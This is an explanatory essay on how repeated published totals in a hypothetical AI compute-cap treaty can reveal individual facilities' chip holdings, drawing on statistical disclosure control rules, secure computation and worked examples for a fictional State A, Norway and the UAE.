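# What Published Compute Totals Reveal over Repeated Declaration Rounds

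## Compute declarations, and what cryptography does and does not hide

A compute declaration is a government's statement of how much AI computing power it and the companies on its territory hold. Researchers who design international agreements on AI want such declarations because each side needs some way to check the other. The simplest thing to check is a compute cap, an agreed upper limit on the computing capacity that a state or group of states may hold. Under a cap, each state would report in regular declaration rounds, perhaps once a quarter, and its rivals would compare the total across all its facilities with the limit.

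Few governments would willingly give a rival the list of facilities behind their declared compute total. Zero-knowledge proofs and secure multiparty computation let a state prove or compute the total while keeping the figures for individual facilities secret, so the rival sees only that total. But over time, a rival can use published totals to infer information about individual facilities.

No compute-cap treaty is in force. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places international proposals to govern compute at the conceptual or early negotiation stage, and notes that they depend on tools, including privacy-preserving verification, that do not yet exist in a form governments could rely on. The United States and China have made much narrower agreements. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI to be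 held in November (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November their presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to Udinmwen (2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

### Why count chips, and in what unit

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing hardware. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) singles out hardware because it is physical, so states can place controls on it that others can check. Specialised AI chips also outperform other hardware by so much that a serious developer can hardly do without them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the fast memory AI chips need, and one Dutch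 company, ASML, builds the most advanced lithography machines. Because so few companies can make AI chips, an inspector can start counting them at the factory.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reject electricity as an alternative basis for accounting because it has so many other uses. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because distributed training (one training run spread over several sites) may let many small sites act as one large one. They describe a method called compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done and then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. This works only if the verifier already knows how many chips there are.

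Chips differ greatly in speed, so a bare count would mislead. Most proposals that need a common unit use the H100-equivalent, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a given set of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest definition. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty defines one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 990 by 16 gives a score of 15,840, and a chip with twice that score counts as two H100-equivalents.

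The unit leaves out memory, and MIRI's original draft likewise required states to register clusters based on processing speed alone. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) simulates an evader who spreads a forbidden training run over thousands of small clusters, each below the registration threshold. MIRI then added a memory threshold, so that states would also have to register clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount on 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this change nearly doubles the evader's cost and requires five times as many clusters. A declared total therefore depends on a convention that the parties may revise.

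### What states would declare, to whom and how often

The MIRI draft is the most detailed. States would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part) and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. To make this enforceable, every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each state would submit a register of the chips in these clusters, listing their location, type, quantity, interconnections and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

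The register would go to a new Coalition Technical Body, which would pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. The two main rivals would therefore see each other's complete lists, and cryptography would play no part in that step. Scher and colleagues also sketch a gentler path towards the treaty. The two powers would begin with yearly confidential disclosures that include the locations and capacities of data centres, while other countries would volunteer less, such as the number of data centres above some agreed size.

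Baker and colleagues set their threshold far higher, at thousands of high-end chips working for months. Owners and users of that much hardware would make confidential declarations of what they own and what they use it for. Declarations of use would contain AI model weights, training data and code, which are an AI company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues consider declarations of ownership less sensitive, but add that the same confidentiality technology could protect these too if states wished. Of these proposals, this suggestion comes closest to keeping the individual entries secret while revealing their total.

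Most other proposals include declarations too. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including the four already described from MIRI, Baker's group and Harack's group. Seven of the eight include a registry of where chips are, and five include reports on how owners use their compute. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing capacity to come under control through declarations states make when they join, with detection reserved for whatever remains hidden.

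Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate thresholds for the size of a training run and for processing speed, but no cap on a country's total stock of chips. Two of the proposals, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre, set hard limits on speed of 10^19 and 10^20 operations per second, roughly what 10,000 and 100,000 H100s deliver, respectively. Two proposals do include limits on chip production, and the MIRI draft would let the United States and China jointly restrict how many AI chips the world makes in a year. A cap on a state's total holdings, checked by publishing only the total, would therefore go beyond these proposals. It is a fairly natural next step, since a limit on production reduces the existing stock only slowly, as old chips wear out.

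### What a rival wants to learn

A rival would first want to know how large the biggest sites are, because size determines the speed of a breakout (a rush to build a forbidden AI system before others can react). Scher and colleagues calculate that 1,000 H100-equivalents need about 12 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, while 100,000 need less than three hours. If distributed training worked with little loss, as Harack and colleagues assume in their deliberately pessimistic scenario, the size of any one site would be a weaker guide to what a state can build, but it would still be very useful to a rival choosing what to bomb.

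Governments also have a reason to hide the locations of their chips, because, as Baker and colleagues concede, an adversary could use declarations of ownership to choose military targets. Scher and colleagues count this vulnerability as an advantage of gathering chips into a few places, since concentrated hardware is easier to monitor and to strike in a crisis, and the prospect of a strike should discourage cheating. A government that expects to be the target of such a strike may be unwilling to publish the locations.

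A jump in capacity at one site also shows when new chips arrived and may be a sign of a coming project. Headroom, the cap minus the true total, is the capacity a state may still add without breaking the agreement. A rival who knows a state's headroom can plan around whether that state can expand at once or must retire old chips before it installs new ones.

Companies also have reasons for secrecy, since a cloud provider's expansion plans are worth money to its competitors. Baker and colleagues observe that past verification schemes had to avoid leaking trade secrets as well as security secrets, though the trade secrets were less urgent. Scher and colleagues expect that military and intelligence agencies may want no outside monitoring of their data centres at all. Harack and colleagues call the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff, because states believe that the openness needed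 to demonstrate compliance makes them less safe.

Cryptographic tools would let states disclose less, which would perhaps make an agreement easier to reach. States would have little use for hidden lists if they could tell each other where their data centres were, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their nuclear weapon bases. Baker and colleagues cite this precedent as evidence that the risk of targeting need not block declarations of ownership, and they suggest deterrence and physical shielding as further protection. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms also included a classified exchange of coordinates and site diagrams. But START took nine years of on-and-off negotiation and bound two governments that owned all the weapons in question, whereas most AI data centres belong to private firms with customers to protect.

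### What the cryptography guarantees

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything beyond its truth. *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026) sets out the standard definition, in which the prover shows that it knows a private "witness" *w* that stands in the right relation to a public input *x*. For a compute cap, *x* would contain the cap, the published total and a cryptographic commitment to each facility's figure, which fixes the figure without showing it. The witness would be the figures themselves, and the relation would be that they match the commitments, add up to the total and stay under the cap. An honest prover with a valid witness always or almost always convinces the verifier, and a prover without one almost never does. The definition also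 requires that someone who knows only *x* could produce a fake record of the exchange that no efficient test can tell from a real one. Since the fake can be made without knowing the facility figures, the verifier can't learn anything more about them from the real exchange. Some modern versions, known as zk-SNARKs, shrink the whole exchange to a single short string that anyone can check.

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a result from their private numbers without showing those numbers to each other or to a trusted collector. Addition is the easiest case. Suppose three servers, run by different organisations, do the work, and all sums wrap around at 10,000, as a clock wraps around at 12. An operator with the figure 900 picks two random numbers, say 4,213 and 7,950, and then a third, 8,737, so that the three add up to 20,900, which wraps around to 900. Each server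 gets one of the three. Every other operator does the same with its own figure, each server adds up the numbers it holds, and the three subtotals add up to the true total. Even two servers that pool their numbers see only random ones, so all three would have to collude to recover an operator's figure. The formal standard is that nobody may learn more from the protocol than they would from an imaginary honest broker who collects every figure, announces the result and forgets the rest.

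Both guarantees cover everything except the agreed output and what can be inferred from it. If only two operators took part in the addition, each could subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's, even if the protocol worked perfectly. The honest broker would have revealed just as much. The choice of output therefore matters a great deal. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe devices that would show that a training run met some requirement without revealing how much compute it used, and Baker and colleagues note that a test with only a "pass" or "fail" result can reveal little. A total reveals more because it has several digits and the state publishes a new one every round.

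Neither tool checks whether the figures are true. A proof shows that the hidden numbers add up, but a state that leaves a data centre out of its list can still produce a valid one. Inspectors still have to count chips, and Scher and Thiergart propose that they visit sites and install cameras to make sure that declared chips are not moved. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge a similar limit to their own devices, which provide no information about data centres that lack them.

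It is uncertain how soon states could use these methods, mostly because it is hard to prove things about AI workloads. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft for rival states, keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a "plan B" until they mature and relies for now on sealed-off computers inside guarded buildings. Baker and colleagues look to Confidential Computing, a feature of some AI chips that achieves the effect of multiparty computation in hardware by running an approved program on encrypted data from several parties and signing the result. They expect present versions to be hackable. Adding up ten facility figures is much less demanding mathematically, so it is reasonable to assume that the cryptography works and ask what a rival learns anyway.

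### State A

State A is a hypothetical country with ten facilities and an agreed cap of 2,200, where all figures are in thousands of H100-equivalents unless written out in full. At the 2025 price, its two million H100-equivalents would cost about $60 billion. Its largest facility would draw about 900 megawatts, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb that 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 10 megawatts. State A declares its capacity every quarter. In round 2, Facility 2 adds 120. In round 3, Facility 11 opens with 60. In round 4, Facility 3 adds 70 and Facility 4 retires 50.

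| Facility | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 300 | 420 | 420 | 420 |
| 3 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 320 |
| 4 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 100 |
| 5 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 6 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 7 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 8 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 9 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 11 (new) | – | – | 60 | 60 |
| **Published total** | **2,000** | **2,120** | **2,180** | **2,200** |
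| Headroom under the cap of 2,200 | 200 | 80 | 20 | 0 |

If the cryptography works, State A's rivals see the row of totals and, because they know the cap, can work out the row of headroom. The rows for single facilities stay hidden. Yet Facility 1 holds 45 per cent of the first total, which statisticians would call dominance, and anyone can subtract each total from the next (differencing) to get 120, 60 and 20. Random noise would make both the dominance and the differences less informative, but State A ends the year exactly at its cap, where even a small error could make a compliant state appear to have exceeded it.

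## What a single published total reveals

When State A publishes its first declaration, its rivals learn that its facilities hold 2,000 chips in total. Any such total is an upper bound on each facility's holdings, since no facility can hold a negative number of chips. The second-largest facility can hold at most 1,000, because otherwise the two largest would together exceed the total. If the rivals also know that there are ten sites, they can infer that the largest holds at least the average, 200.

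These bounds are loose. Facility 1 holds 900, so a rival who used the total as an estimate of its size would overestimate it by 122 per cent. The error shrinks quickly as the largest facility's share of the total grows. The total overstates that facility's size by 11 per cent when its share is 90 per cent, and by 1 per cent when its share is 99 per cent.

Statistical offices faced this problem long before anyone proposed counting AI chips. They publish figures such as an industry's total sales in one region, where a single firm may have made most of the sales, and they protect such firms with methods called statistical disclosure control. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a reference work for European statistical offices, defines a disclosure as any case where someone learns something new about a person or organisation from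 released data. Learning an approximate figure can be enough. *Magnitude tabular data*, the handbook's chapter on tables of sums, gives the example of a region with one large mining company and 50 tiny ones, where the large company makes 99 per cent of the sales. A competitor in the next region may not know all 51 firms, but it surely knows the large one, so it can learn that firm's sales almost exactly from the published total. Likewise, a rival state may miss many small clusters of chips and still know where the largest campus is.

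### Readers who contributed to the total

A rival that reads State A's national total contributed nothing to it, so it has no figure of its own to subtract. If the members of an agreement instead publish only a joint total, the sum of their national figures, each member can subtract its own. Two members would learn each other's figures exactly, just as two operators would, so they might as well exchange their national totals.

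Adding a small third member does little to hide the two large members' holdings from each other. Suppose three members hold 3,000, 2,000 and 100, for a joint total of 5,100. The member with 2,000 subtracts its own figure and gets an upper bound of 3,100 on the largest member's holdings, which is 3 per cent too high. The member with 3,000 gets an upper bound of 2,100 for the other large member, which is 5 per cent too high. Neither error can exceed the smallest member's holdings. The smallest member learns much less, because it can work out only that the other two hold 5,000 together.

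The number of members matters less than how much the small ones hold in total. Twenty small members with 10 each would add 200 to the joint total, and the member with 2,000 would still know the largest member's figure to within 7 per cent. The error would reach 10 per cent only if the small members together held at least 300.

Members can also pool what they know. If the two large members share their figures, they can subtract both from 5,100 and get the small member's 100 exactly. *Magnitude tabular data* describes such a coalition of competing companies as rather theoretical, and a financial adviser who works for several of them as a likelier threat. Among states the coalition is quite realistic, because allies already share intelligence. A chip supplier with customers in several countries could pose the same threat as the adviser.

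Contributors to a national total can do the same subtraction. A company that runs a facility in State A knows its own figure, and if the company is foreign, its home government may be able to get that figure too. State A therefore has to consider how much the total reveals to a reader who already knows one entry.

### Four tests for a safe total

Statisticians have rules for deciding whether a total is safe to publish. In these rules, X is the total and x₁, x₂ and so on are the contributions, from largest to smallest. The table applies each rule to State A's first declaration, where x₁ is 900 and x₂ is 300, and to the joint total of 5,100.

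| Rule | A total is unsafe when | State A | Joint total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum frequency, *n* = 3 | it has fewer than *n* contributors | Safe (10 contributors) | Safe (3 contributors) |
| (*n*,*k*) dominance, *n* = 1, *k* = 60 | x₁ + … + xₙ > (*k*/100) × X | Safe (45%) | Safe (59%) |
| *p*%, *p* = 10 | X − x₁ − x₂ < (*p*/100) × x₁ | Safe (800 against 90) | Unsafe (100 against 300) |
| (*p*,*q*), *p* = 10, *q* = 10 | X − x₁ − x₂ < (*p*/*q*) × x₁ | Unsafe (800 against 900) | Unsafe (100 against 3,000) |

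The minimum-frequency rule prevents only exact disclosure. A total with one contributor is that contributor's figure, and when there are two, each can subtract its own figure to get the other's, so the usual minimum is three. An office that worries that contributors will pool their figures can raise the minimum, but it rarely knows how far. *Magnitude tabular data* gives the example of a total over 100 companies, 99 of which are on the stock market and publish their figures anyway. Anyone can subtract those 99 figures from the total to get the hundredth company's, yet it would be absurd to treat every total with fewer than 101 contributors as unsafe.

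The (*n*,*k*) dominance rule limits the combined share of the *n* largest contributors to *k* per cent of a total. According to *Current Federal Statistical Agency Practices*, a survey of 14 US agencies in a 2005 guide to disclosure control, the Economic Research Service of the US agriculture department required each respondent to make up less than 60 per cent of a published total unless it had agreed in writing to a higher share. State A would pass this test, since Facility 1 holds 45 per cent of its total.

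The joint total passes it too, because the largest member accounts for only 59 per cent, but the other large member can calculate the largest member's figure to within about 3 per cent. A rule that tests one contributor at a time doesn't account for what the second-largest contributor knows. *Magnitude tabular data* calls such a rule inadequate for this reason, even when combined with a minimum frequency. It gives the example of a total of 100,000 whose two largest contributors supply 50,000 and 49,000. The total passes a 90 per cent dominance test, but the second-largest contributor can estimate the largest contribution to within 2 per cent.

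The *p*% rule limits how closely the second-largest contributor can estimate the largest contribution, x₁. That contributor can subtract its own figure from the total to get X − x₂, which exceeds x₁ by the sum of all the smaller contributions, X − x₂ − x₁. The rule requires this remainder to be at least *p* per cent of x₁. Any other contributor estimating someone else's figure this way makes a larger relative error, so a total that protects the largest contributor from the second-largest protects everyone. For State A the remainder is 800. The rule requires only 90 at *p* = 10, and the total would pass at any *p* up to 88.

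A dominance rule can also account for the runner-up by limiting the combined share of the two largest contributors. Rearranged, the (2,*k*) rule makes a total unsafe when the same remainder, X − x₁ − x₂, is less than 100 − *k* per cent of X. Both rules therefore test the same error, but the *p*% rule compares it with x₁, the figure that needs protection, and the (2,*k*) rule compares it with X. *Magnitude tabular data* describes the *p*% rule as more natural and recommends it, because the (2,*k*) rule tends to overprotect.

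In one example, a published total of 110,000 includes two leading contributions of 52,000 and 50,000. The runner-up's estimate of the largest contribution is 60,000, which is 15 per cent too high, so the total is safe under the *p*% rule at *p* = 10. The corresponding dominance rule has *k* = 100 × 100/(100 + *p*), or 90.9, which limits the two leaders' combined contribution to 100,000. They hold 102,000, so the total is unsafe under that rule. Any total that passes the dominance rule with this *k* also passes the *p*% rule, so switching to *p*% lets an office publish more at the same level of protection. The US guide's chapter *Methods for Tabular Data* also favours the *p*% rule, partly because it protects more consistently than any single dominance rule.

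Under the *p*% rule, statisticians assume that the reader knows little about the small contributors beforehand. In the US chapter, this means that the reader knows each figure to within 100 per cent, or only that it lies between zero and twice its true value. The (*p*,*q*) rule replaces the 100 per cent with *q* per cent, the accuracy with which the reader can already estimate the smaller contributions. The reader subtracts those estimates and x₂ from the published total, which gives x₁ with an error of at most *q* per cent of the smaller contributions' sum. In *p q rule*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, the ratio *p*/*q* represents the information gained through publication.

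This changes the result for State A. Suppose an observer knows Facility 2's figure and can estimate the eight smaller facilities to within 10 per cent. Those eight hold 800, so the observer's estimates of their sum and of Facility 1 are each off by at most 80. That is less than 9 per cent of Facility 1's 900, so the total fails at *p* = 10. Equivalently, the rule requires the remainder to be at least as large as Facility 1, and 800 is less than 900. The total also fails in the other three rounds, when the remainder is 800, 860 and 880.

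The outcome depends heavily on *q*. The total becomes safe once the observer's estimates are off by more than about 11 per cent, and if they are off by 20 per cent, the error on Facility 1 could reach 18 per cent. An outside rival that also had to estimate Facility 2, again to within 10 per cent, would know Facility 1 to within 12 per cent. These are worst cases, in which every estimate is wrong in the same direction. In practice some would be too high and others too low, so the observer would usually do better. A later section therefore examines how accurate outside estimates of data centres are.

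The US version of the definition applies *q* to every contributor, including the largest, and requires *q* to be greater than *p*, since otherwise the reader would have known the largest figure to within *p* per cent before publication. The European version, which the calculation for State A follows, applies *q* only to the smaller contributors. This seems to suit compute declarations better, since a rival may know a country's ordinary commercial data centres well but know very little about the site its government most wants to hide.

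### Protecting facilities or companies

So far each facility has counted as a separate contributor, but a company may own several. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis adds up all of a company's records before it applies the *p*% rule, according to *Current Federal Statistical Agency Practices*. *Magnitude tabular data* advises the same grouping, because the three largest contributors to a total could be branches of one firm.

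Grouping facilities by owner can reverse the result of the *p*% rule. Suppose that one company owns State A's Facilities 1, 3 and 4, with a combined capacity of 1,300, a second owns Facilities 2, 5, 6 and 7, with 580, and other firms own the remaining three sites, with 120. The second company can subtract its own 580 from the total of 2,000 and estimate its competitor's capacity at 1,420, which is only 9 per cent too high. The total now fails the rule at *p* = 10, because the remainder of 120 is less than the required 130. It passed when tested by facility, with a remainder of 800 against a required 90.

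A company that owns several facilities can also combine their figures without forming a coalition. If the facilities in State A all had separate owners, the operators of Facilities 2 to 8 would all have to share their figures to estimate Facility 1's capacity to within 10 per cent, but a single company that owned those seven sites could do it alone.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. (Epoch converts chips to H100-equivalents by their speed on 8-bit numbers, whereas MIRI's treaty uses 16-bit numbers.) Publishing a total for the whole world would still be safe for these companies under the *p*% rule. Even if two of the five owned nearly all of that 71 per cent, everyone else would hold 29 per cent, which is at least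 40 per cent of the largest company's holding. Ownership would probably be more concentrated in a total for the United States alone, since all five companies are American.

Whether to protect facilities or companies depends on the threat. If the worry is air strikes, it doesn't matter who owns a site. If the worry is commercial, a cloud provider may not mind competitors estimating the capacity of one of its many buildings as long as its overall capacity stays hidden. The company test is stricter, because merging sites makes the largest contributors larger and the remainder smaller. A total that is safe for companies is therefore also safe for their facilities, provided each facility has only one owner.

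That proviso often fails for AI data centres, because the company that uses the chips may not own them. ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* describes a campus in northern Norway where the cloud company Nscale is adding more than 30,000 Nvidia Rubin chips for Microsoft to rent, in space originally intended for OpenAI. Epoch AI's list of the largest AI data centres includes a site called Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, which Amazon owns. If the secret is how much compute Anthropic can use, a test that groups sites by owner will not protect it. Baker and colleagues want declarations from both owners and users, so a treaty that adopted their scheme might need to test the same total twice, once with sites grouped by owner and once by user.

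### Countries with one large campus

If one campus holds most of a country's AI compute, publishing the national total in effect declares that campus's compute. Norway is likely to be in this position soon. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway*, the campus Nscale is building, which was still under construction in August, should hold about 265,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* describes a second site, in the south of the country, that already holds about 51,000.

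If these two sites were all that Norway had, its total would be 316 and Narvik would hold 84 per cent of it. A rival who took the total as Narvik's size would overestimate it by 19 per cent. If the rival first subtracted an estimate of the southern site that was wrong by 10 per cent, the figure for Narvik would be off by only 2 per cent. CoreWeave, an American company, could subtract its own exact figure and get Narvik's exactly. Even if Norway kept both entries secret with a flawless zero-knowledge proof, the published total would still allow these calculations.

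Norway surely has smaller clusters too, which would make the result slightly less precise. Together they would have to hold about 26.5, half as much as the CoreWeave site, to make the total safe at *p* = 10. Epoch's figures are already public, so a rival would have some information to start with, but the official total would replace a projection from satellite images and company statements with a figure that the Norwegian government vouches for.

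Norway could pass the test on paper by counting each building as a facility. If Narvik consisted of five buildings with 53 each, no contributor would hold more than 17 per cent of the total, and the remainder would be 210, far above the 5.3 that the *p*% rule requires. This would protect nothing, because everyone knows that the buildings stand side by side. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings with the same hardware owner or operator as one data centre, using less than 10 kilometres apart as a rule of thumb. A treaty would need a similar definition for any of these rules to be of much use.

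The United Arab Emirates may soon be in the same position on a far larger scale. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated in late November 2026, listed a campus in Abu Dhabi with no current capacity but projected 253 in December and 2,021 by January 2028, slightly more than all of State A's facilities combined in round 1. Epoch also expected a similar data centre to open in Ajman in December. For the national total to be safe at *p* = 10 in 2028, the country's sites other than the two largest would together have to hold about 202.

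Grouping by company would make that harder. Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* reports that Khazna, a subsidiary of the technology group G42, holds over 70 per cent of the Emirati data-centre market, and Epoch names G42 as the likely owner of the chips at the Abu Dhabi campus. The market share covers all kinds of data centres, so G42's share of AI compute could be higher or lower.

The United States' total would reveal much less about its individual sites. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American AI data centres hold 1,475, 1,019, 818, 770 and 769. The last three together hold 2,357, so an observer who subtracted the second-largest site's exact figure from the national total would still overestimate the largest by at least 160 per cent. A treaty that required every member to publish its total would expose small countries' sites but leave American ones well hidden, so small countries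 might be reluctant to accept it.

A government can decide to publish a total even if someone could use it to estimate what a company reported. According to *Current Federal Statistical Agency Practices*, the US Energy Information Administration did this for some data on energy supply, because a few large companies supplied most of the energy and withholding every unsafe figure would have removed too much of the data. It announced the policy, invited public comments and warned companies that a knowledgeable person might be able to estimate what they had reported. Other agencies ask the affected companies for permission to publish.

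Permission from the largest company may not be enough. If Nscale agreed to reveal Narvik's size, anyone could subtract it from the Norwegian total and get CoreWeave's figure. For some crop and livestock statistics, the US National Agricultural Statistics Service therefore required agreement from every party at risk and let each withdraw it later.

### Secret parameters in a public treaty

The tests work best if the statistical office keeps the values of *p*, *q* and *k* confidential, which *Magnitude tabular data* calls "absolutely essential". *Methods for Tabular Data* gives the example of an office that withholds an unsafe total of 100, along with enough related figures that no one can calculate the total to within 20 per cent. From the rest of the table, a reader works out that the total lies between 80 and 120. A reader who also knows that the office used exactly 20 per cent can conclude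 that the total is 100, because 80 and 120 are 20 per cent below and above it.

The US Census Bureau used the *p*% rule for its economic census and kept the value of *p* secret, whereas the Economic Research Service's 60 per cent limit was public. A statistical office can choose whether to keep such a value secret because it sets its rules alone. States in a compute treaty would have to agree on the rule, so the governments from which State A wants to hide its facilities would have helped to choose *p* and would know its value.

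Publishing State A's total does little harm. Rivals who know that the total passed the test at *p* = 10 can infer that the sites other than the two largest together hold at least a tenth as much compute as the largest. This lowers the upper bound on Facility 1 from 2,000 to 1,818, still double its true size. If State A withholds a total because it fails the test, rivals learn that two facilities hold more than 90 per cent of its compute, and they know from the cap that the total should be no more than 2,200.

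If the parties let each state choose its own *p* and keep it secret, a state could hide a breach of the cap by withholding its total and blaming the rule, and its rivals would have no way to check.

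## What the change between two totals reveals

The statisticians' tests look at one total at a time. Once State A has published two, differencing cancels out every facility that held the same capacity on both dates, which leaves a much shorter sum:

change in total = openings + expansions − retirements

Openings are the capacity of new sites, expansions are what existing sites add, and retirements are the chips that leave service.

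### State A's three changes

| Rounds | Openings | Expansions | Retirements | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 120 (Facility 2) | 0 | 120 |
| 2 to 3 | 60 (Facility 11) | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 3 to 4 | 0 | 70 (Facility 3) | 50 (Facility 4) | 20 |

Facility 1 doesn't appear in this table because its 900 is in all four totals and cancels out each time. The rivals learn about the sites that changed. In round 2 the change equals Facility 2's expansion exactly, and in round 3 it equals the full size of the new Facility 11. Facility 11 makes up less than 3 per cent of the total in which it first appears, and all four totals pass the *p*% rule at *p* = 10 by a wide margin, yet a rival can calculate its size exactly.

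The change in the total shows that Facility 2 gained 120, but not that it now holds 420. Facility 11 held nothing before, so the change equals its full size. If it ever closes, the total will fall by whatever it holds then. A rival that can match every change to the right site will therefore know the size of every site that opened after the first declaration.

The change of 20 in round 4 is harder to interpret. A rival who assumed that one site was responsible would conclude that it had grown by 20, when Facility 3 grew by 70 and Facility 4 shrank by 50. The change proves only that State A added 20 more than it retired. If the operator of Facility 4 believes that only one other site changed, it can add its own reduction of 50 to the 20 and get the exact size of Facility 3's expansion.

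One response is to run the tests on the change as well as on the total. All three of State A's changes would fail because each has fewer than the usual minimum of three contributors, even though the totals have ten or eleven.

Differencing reveals most about a state that is growing and still well below its cap, and it becomes less useful to rivals as the state approaches the cap. After round 3, State A had headroom of 20, so it could install 70 at Facility 3 only by retiring at least 50 somewhere. It is now at its cap and must retire as much capacity as it installs. It could replace a quarter of its stock with newer chips in a single round, and the published change would be zero.

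### Why a stable list of facilities is the worst case

*Statistical disclosure control for HESA*, a review of methods for Britain's Higher Education Statistics Agency, calls differencing the biggest problem in the field and says "it has no solution". An office would have to compare each new table with every table it has published or will publish. Even if it considers only *N* past tables, it must make *N* comparisons. That rises to about *N*² if it also compares the new table with the differences between pairs of old ones, and to about *N*³ if it includes triples.

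A state that publishes one total a quarter could easily check what its past totals reveal. It is harder to judge whether a new total is safe to publish, because that depends on what the state builds next. State A could not have known in round 2 that its total would expose Facility 11 in round 3.

According to the review, most organisations respond by raising the minimum number of contributors to each figure. This works for student numbers, since two large groups drawn from different tables are unlikely to differ by just one person. It does little for compute declarations, because each round covers almost the same list of facilities as the last. Even if a country had a hundred sites in every total, the change between two totals would still expose a site if it was the only one that opened that quarter.

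The number of sites does matter in another way, because with more sites it is more likely that several change at once. Suppose that each site has a 10 per cent chance of changing in any quarter, independently of the others. Among quarters in which anything changes, exactly one site changes in about 59 per cent if the country has ten sites, and in about 3 per cent if it has 50. A rival that assumes one site caused each change will therefore be right more often than not about the smaller country, but almost always wrong about the larger one.

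### The average-salary study

Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, measured what repeated totals reveal in a real application of secure multiparty computation. Surveys of the gender pay gap in the Boston area from 2015 to 2017 used the technique to compute average salaries without collecting anyone's figures. The number of participants is usually public, so a reader can multiply it by the average to get the sum. The results therefore also apply to compute totals.

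The study measures a reader's uncertainty about a secret number as entropy, in bits. If the number can take the values *x* with probabilities Pr(*x*), its entropy is

H = −Σ Pr(*x*) log₂ Pr(*x*)

A number equally likely to be any of 16 values has an entropy of 4 bits, and one the reader already knows has an entropy of zero. For continuous quantities, an integral replaces the sum in the entropy formula. The information a total discloses is the entropy before publication minus the entropy afterwards.

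Baccarini and colleagues divide the participants into an attacker, a target whose figure the attacker wants, and spectators, meaning everyone else. The attacker can subtract its own figure from the total, so only the spectators' figures hide the target's. If all the figures follow the same bell curve, a single run with *n* spectators reveals ½ log₂((*n* + 1)/*n*) bits about the target's figure. With ten spectators that is 0.069 bits, which narrows the attacker's margin of error by about 5 per cent.

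They then run the computation a second time with the same number of spectators. Some spectators take part in both runs and enter the same figure each time, and new ones replace the rest. The target takes part in one run or both. For ten spectators, the table gives the extra information lost through the second run as a percentage of the loss from the first.

| Spectators who take part in both runs | Target takes part in one run | Target takes part in both runs |
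|---|---|---|
| 40% | 18.0% | 40.1% |
| 50% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| 60% | 52.3% | 23.5% |
| 90% | 344% | 5% |
| 100% | Complete disclosure | 0% |

The study reports the first three rows and proves the last. The row for 90 per cent comes from applying the study's formulas to one replaced spectator out of ten.

A target that takes part in both runs is better protected when the same spectators return, because new spectators would give the attacker a different total that includes the same figure. With full overlap, the second total merely repeats the first. A target that takes part in only one run is better protected when some spectators change, because if they all return, the attacker can subtract one total from the other and get the target's figure. The study therefore recommends an overlap of about half, which protects both kinds of target equally. If the overlap stays between 40 and 60 per cent,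 two runs reveal at most about 1.5 times as much information about a participant as one run does.

States can't follow this advice in their declaration rounds, because data centres operate for years and no government would replace half of its facilities every quarter to confuse its rivals. Almost every pair of rounds would fall at the bottom of the table. For example, when State A's Facility 11 opens, it is a target that took part in only one run, and the other ten facilities are spectators that took part in both.

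Facility 1 is in the other column, so the later totals reveal nothing more about it. Repeated declarations reveal the most about sites that open, close or expand, which are the sites a rival watching for a breakout would care about most.

A revision of the study from 2024 extends the analysis to more runs. With three runs, disclosure is lowest when each pair shares a third of its spectators, and with four, the best share is also close to a third. To minimize disclosure, a state that declared every quarter would need even more turnover among spectators than one that declared twice.

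The results assume that returning participants enter the same figure each time. Baccarini and colleagues say their analysis no longer applies if the runs are so far apart that the figures have changed significantly. Salaries may change little over a short period, but AI data centres can grow a lot in a quarter.

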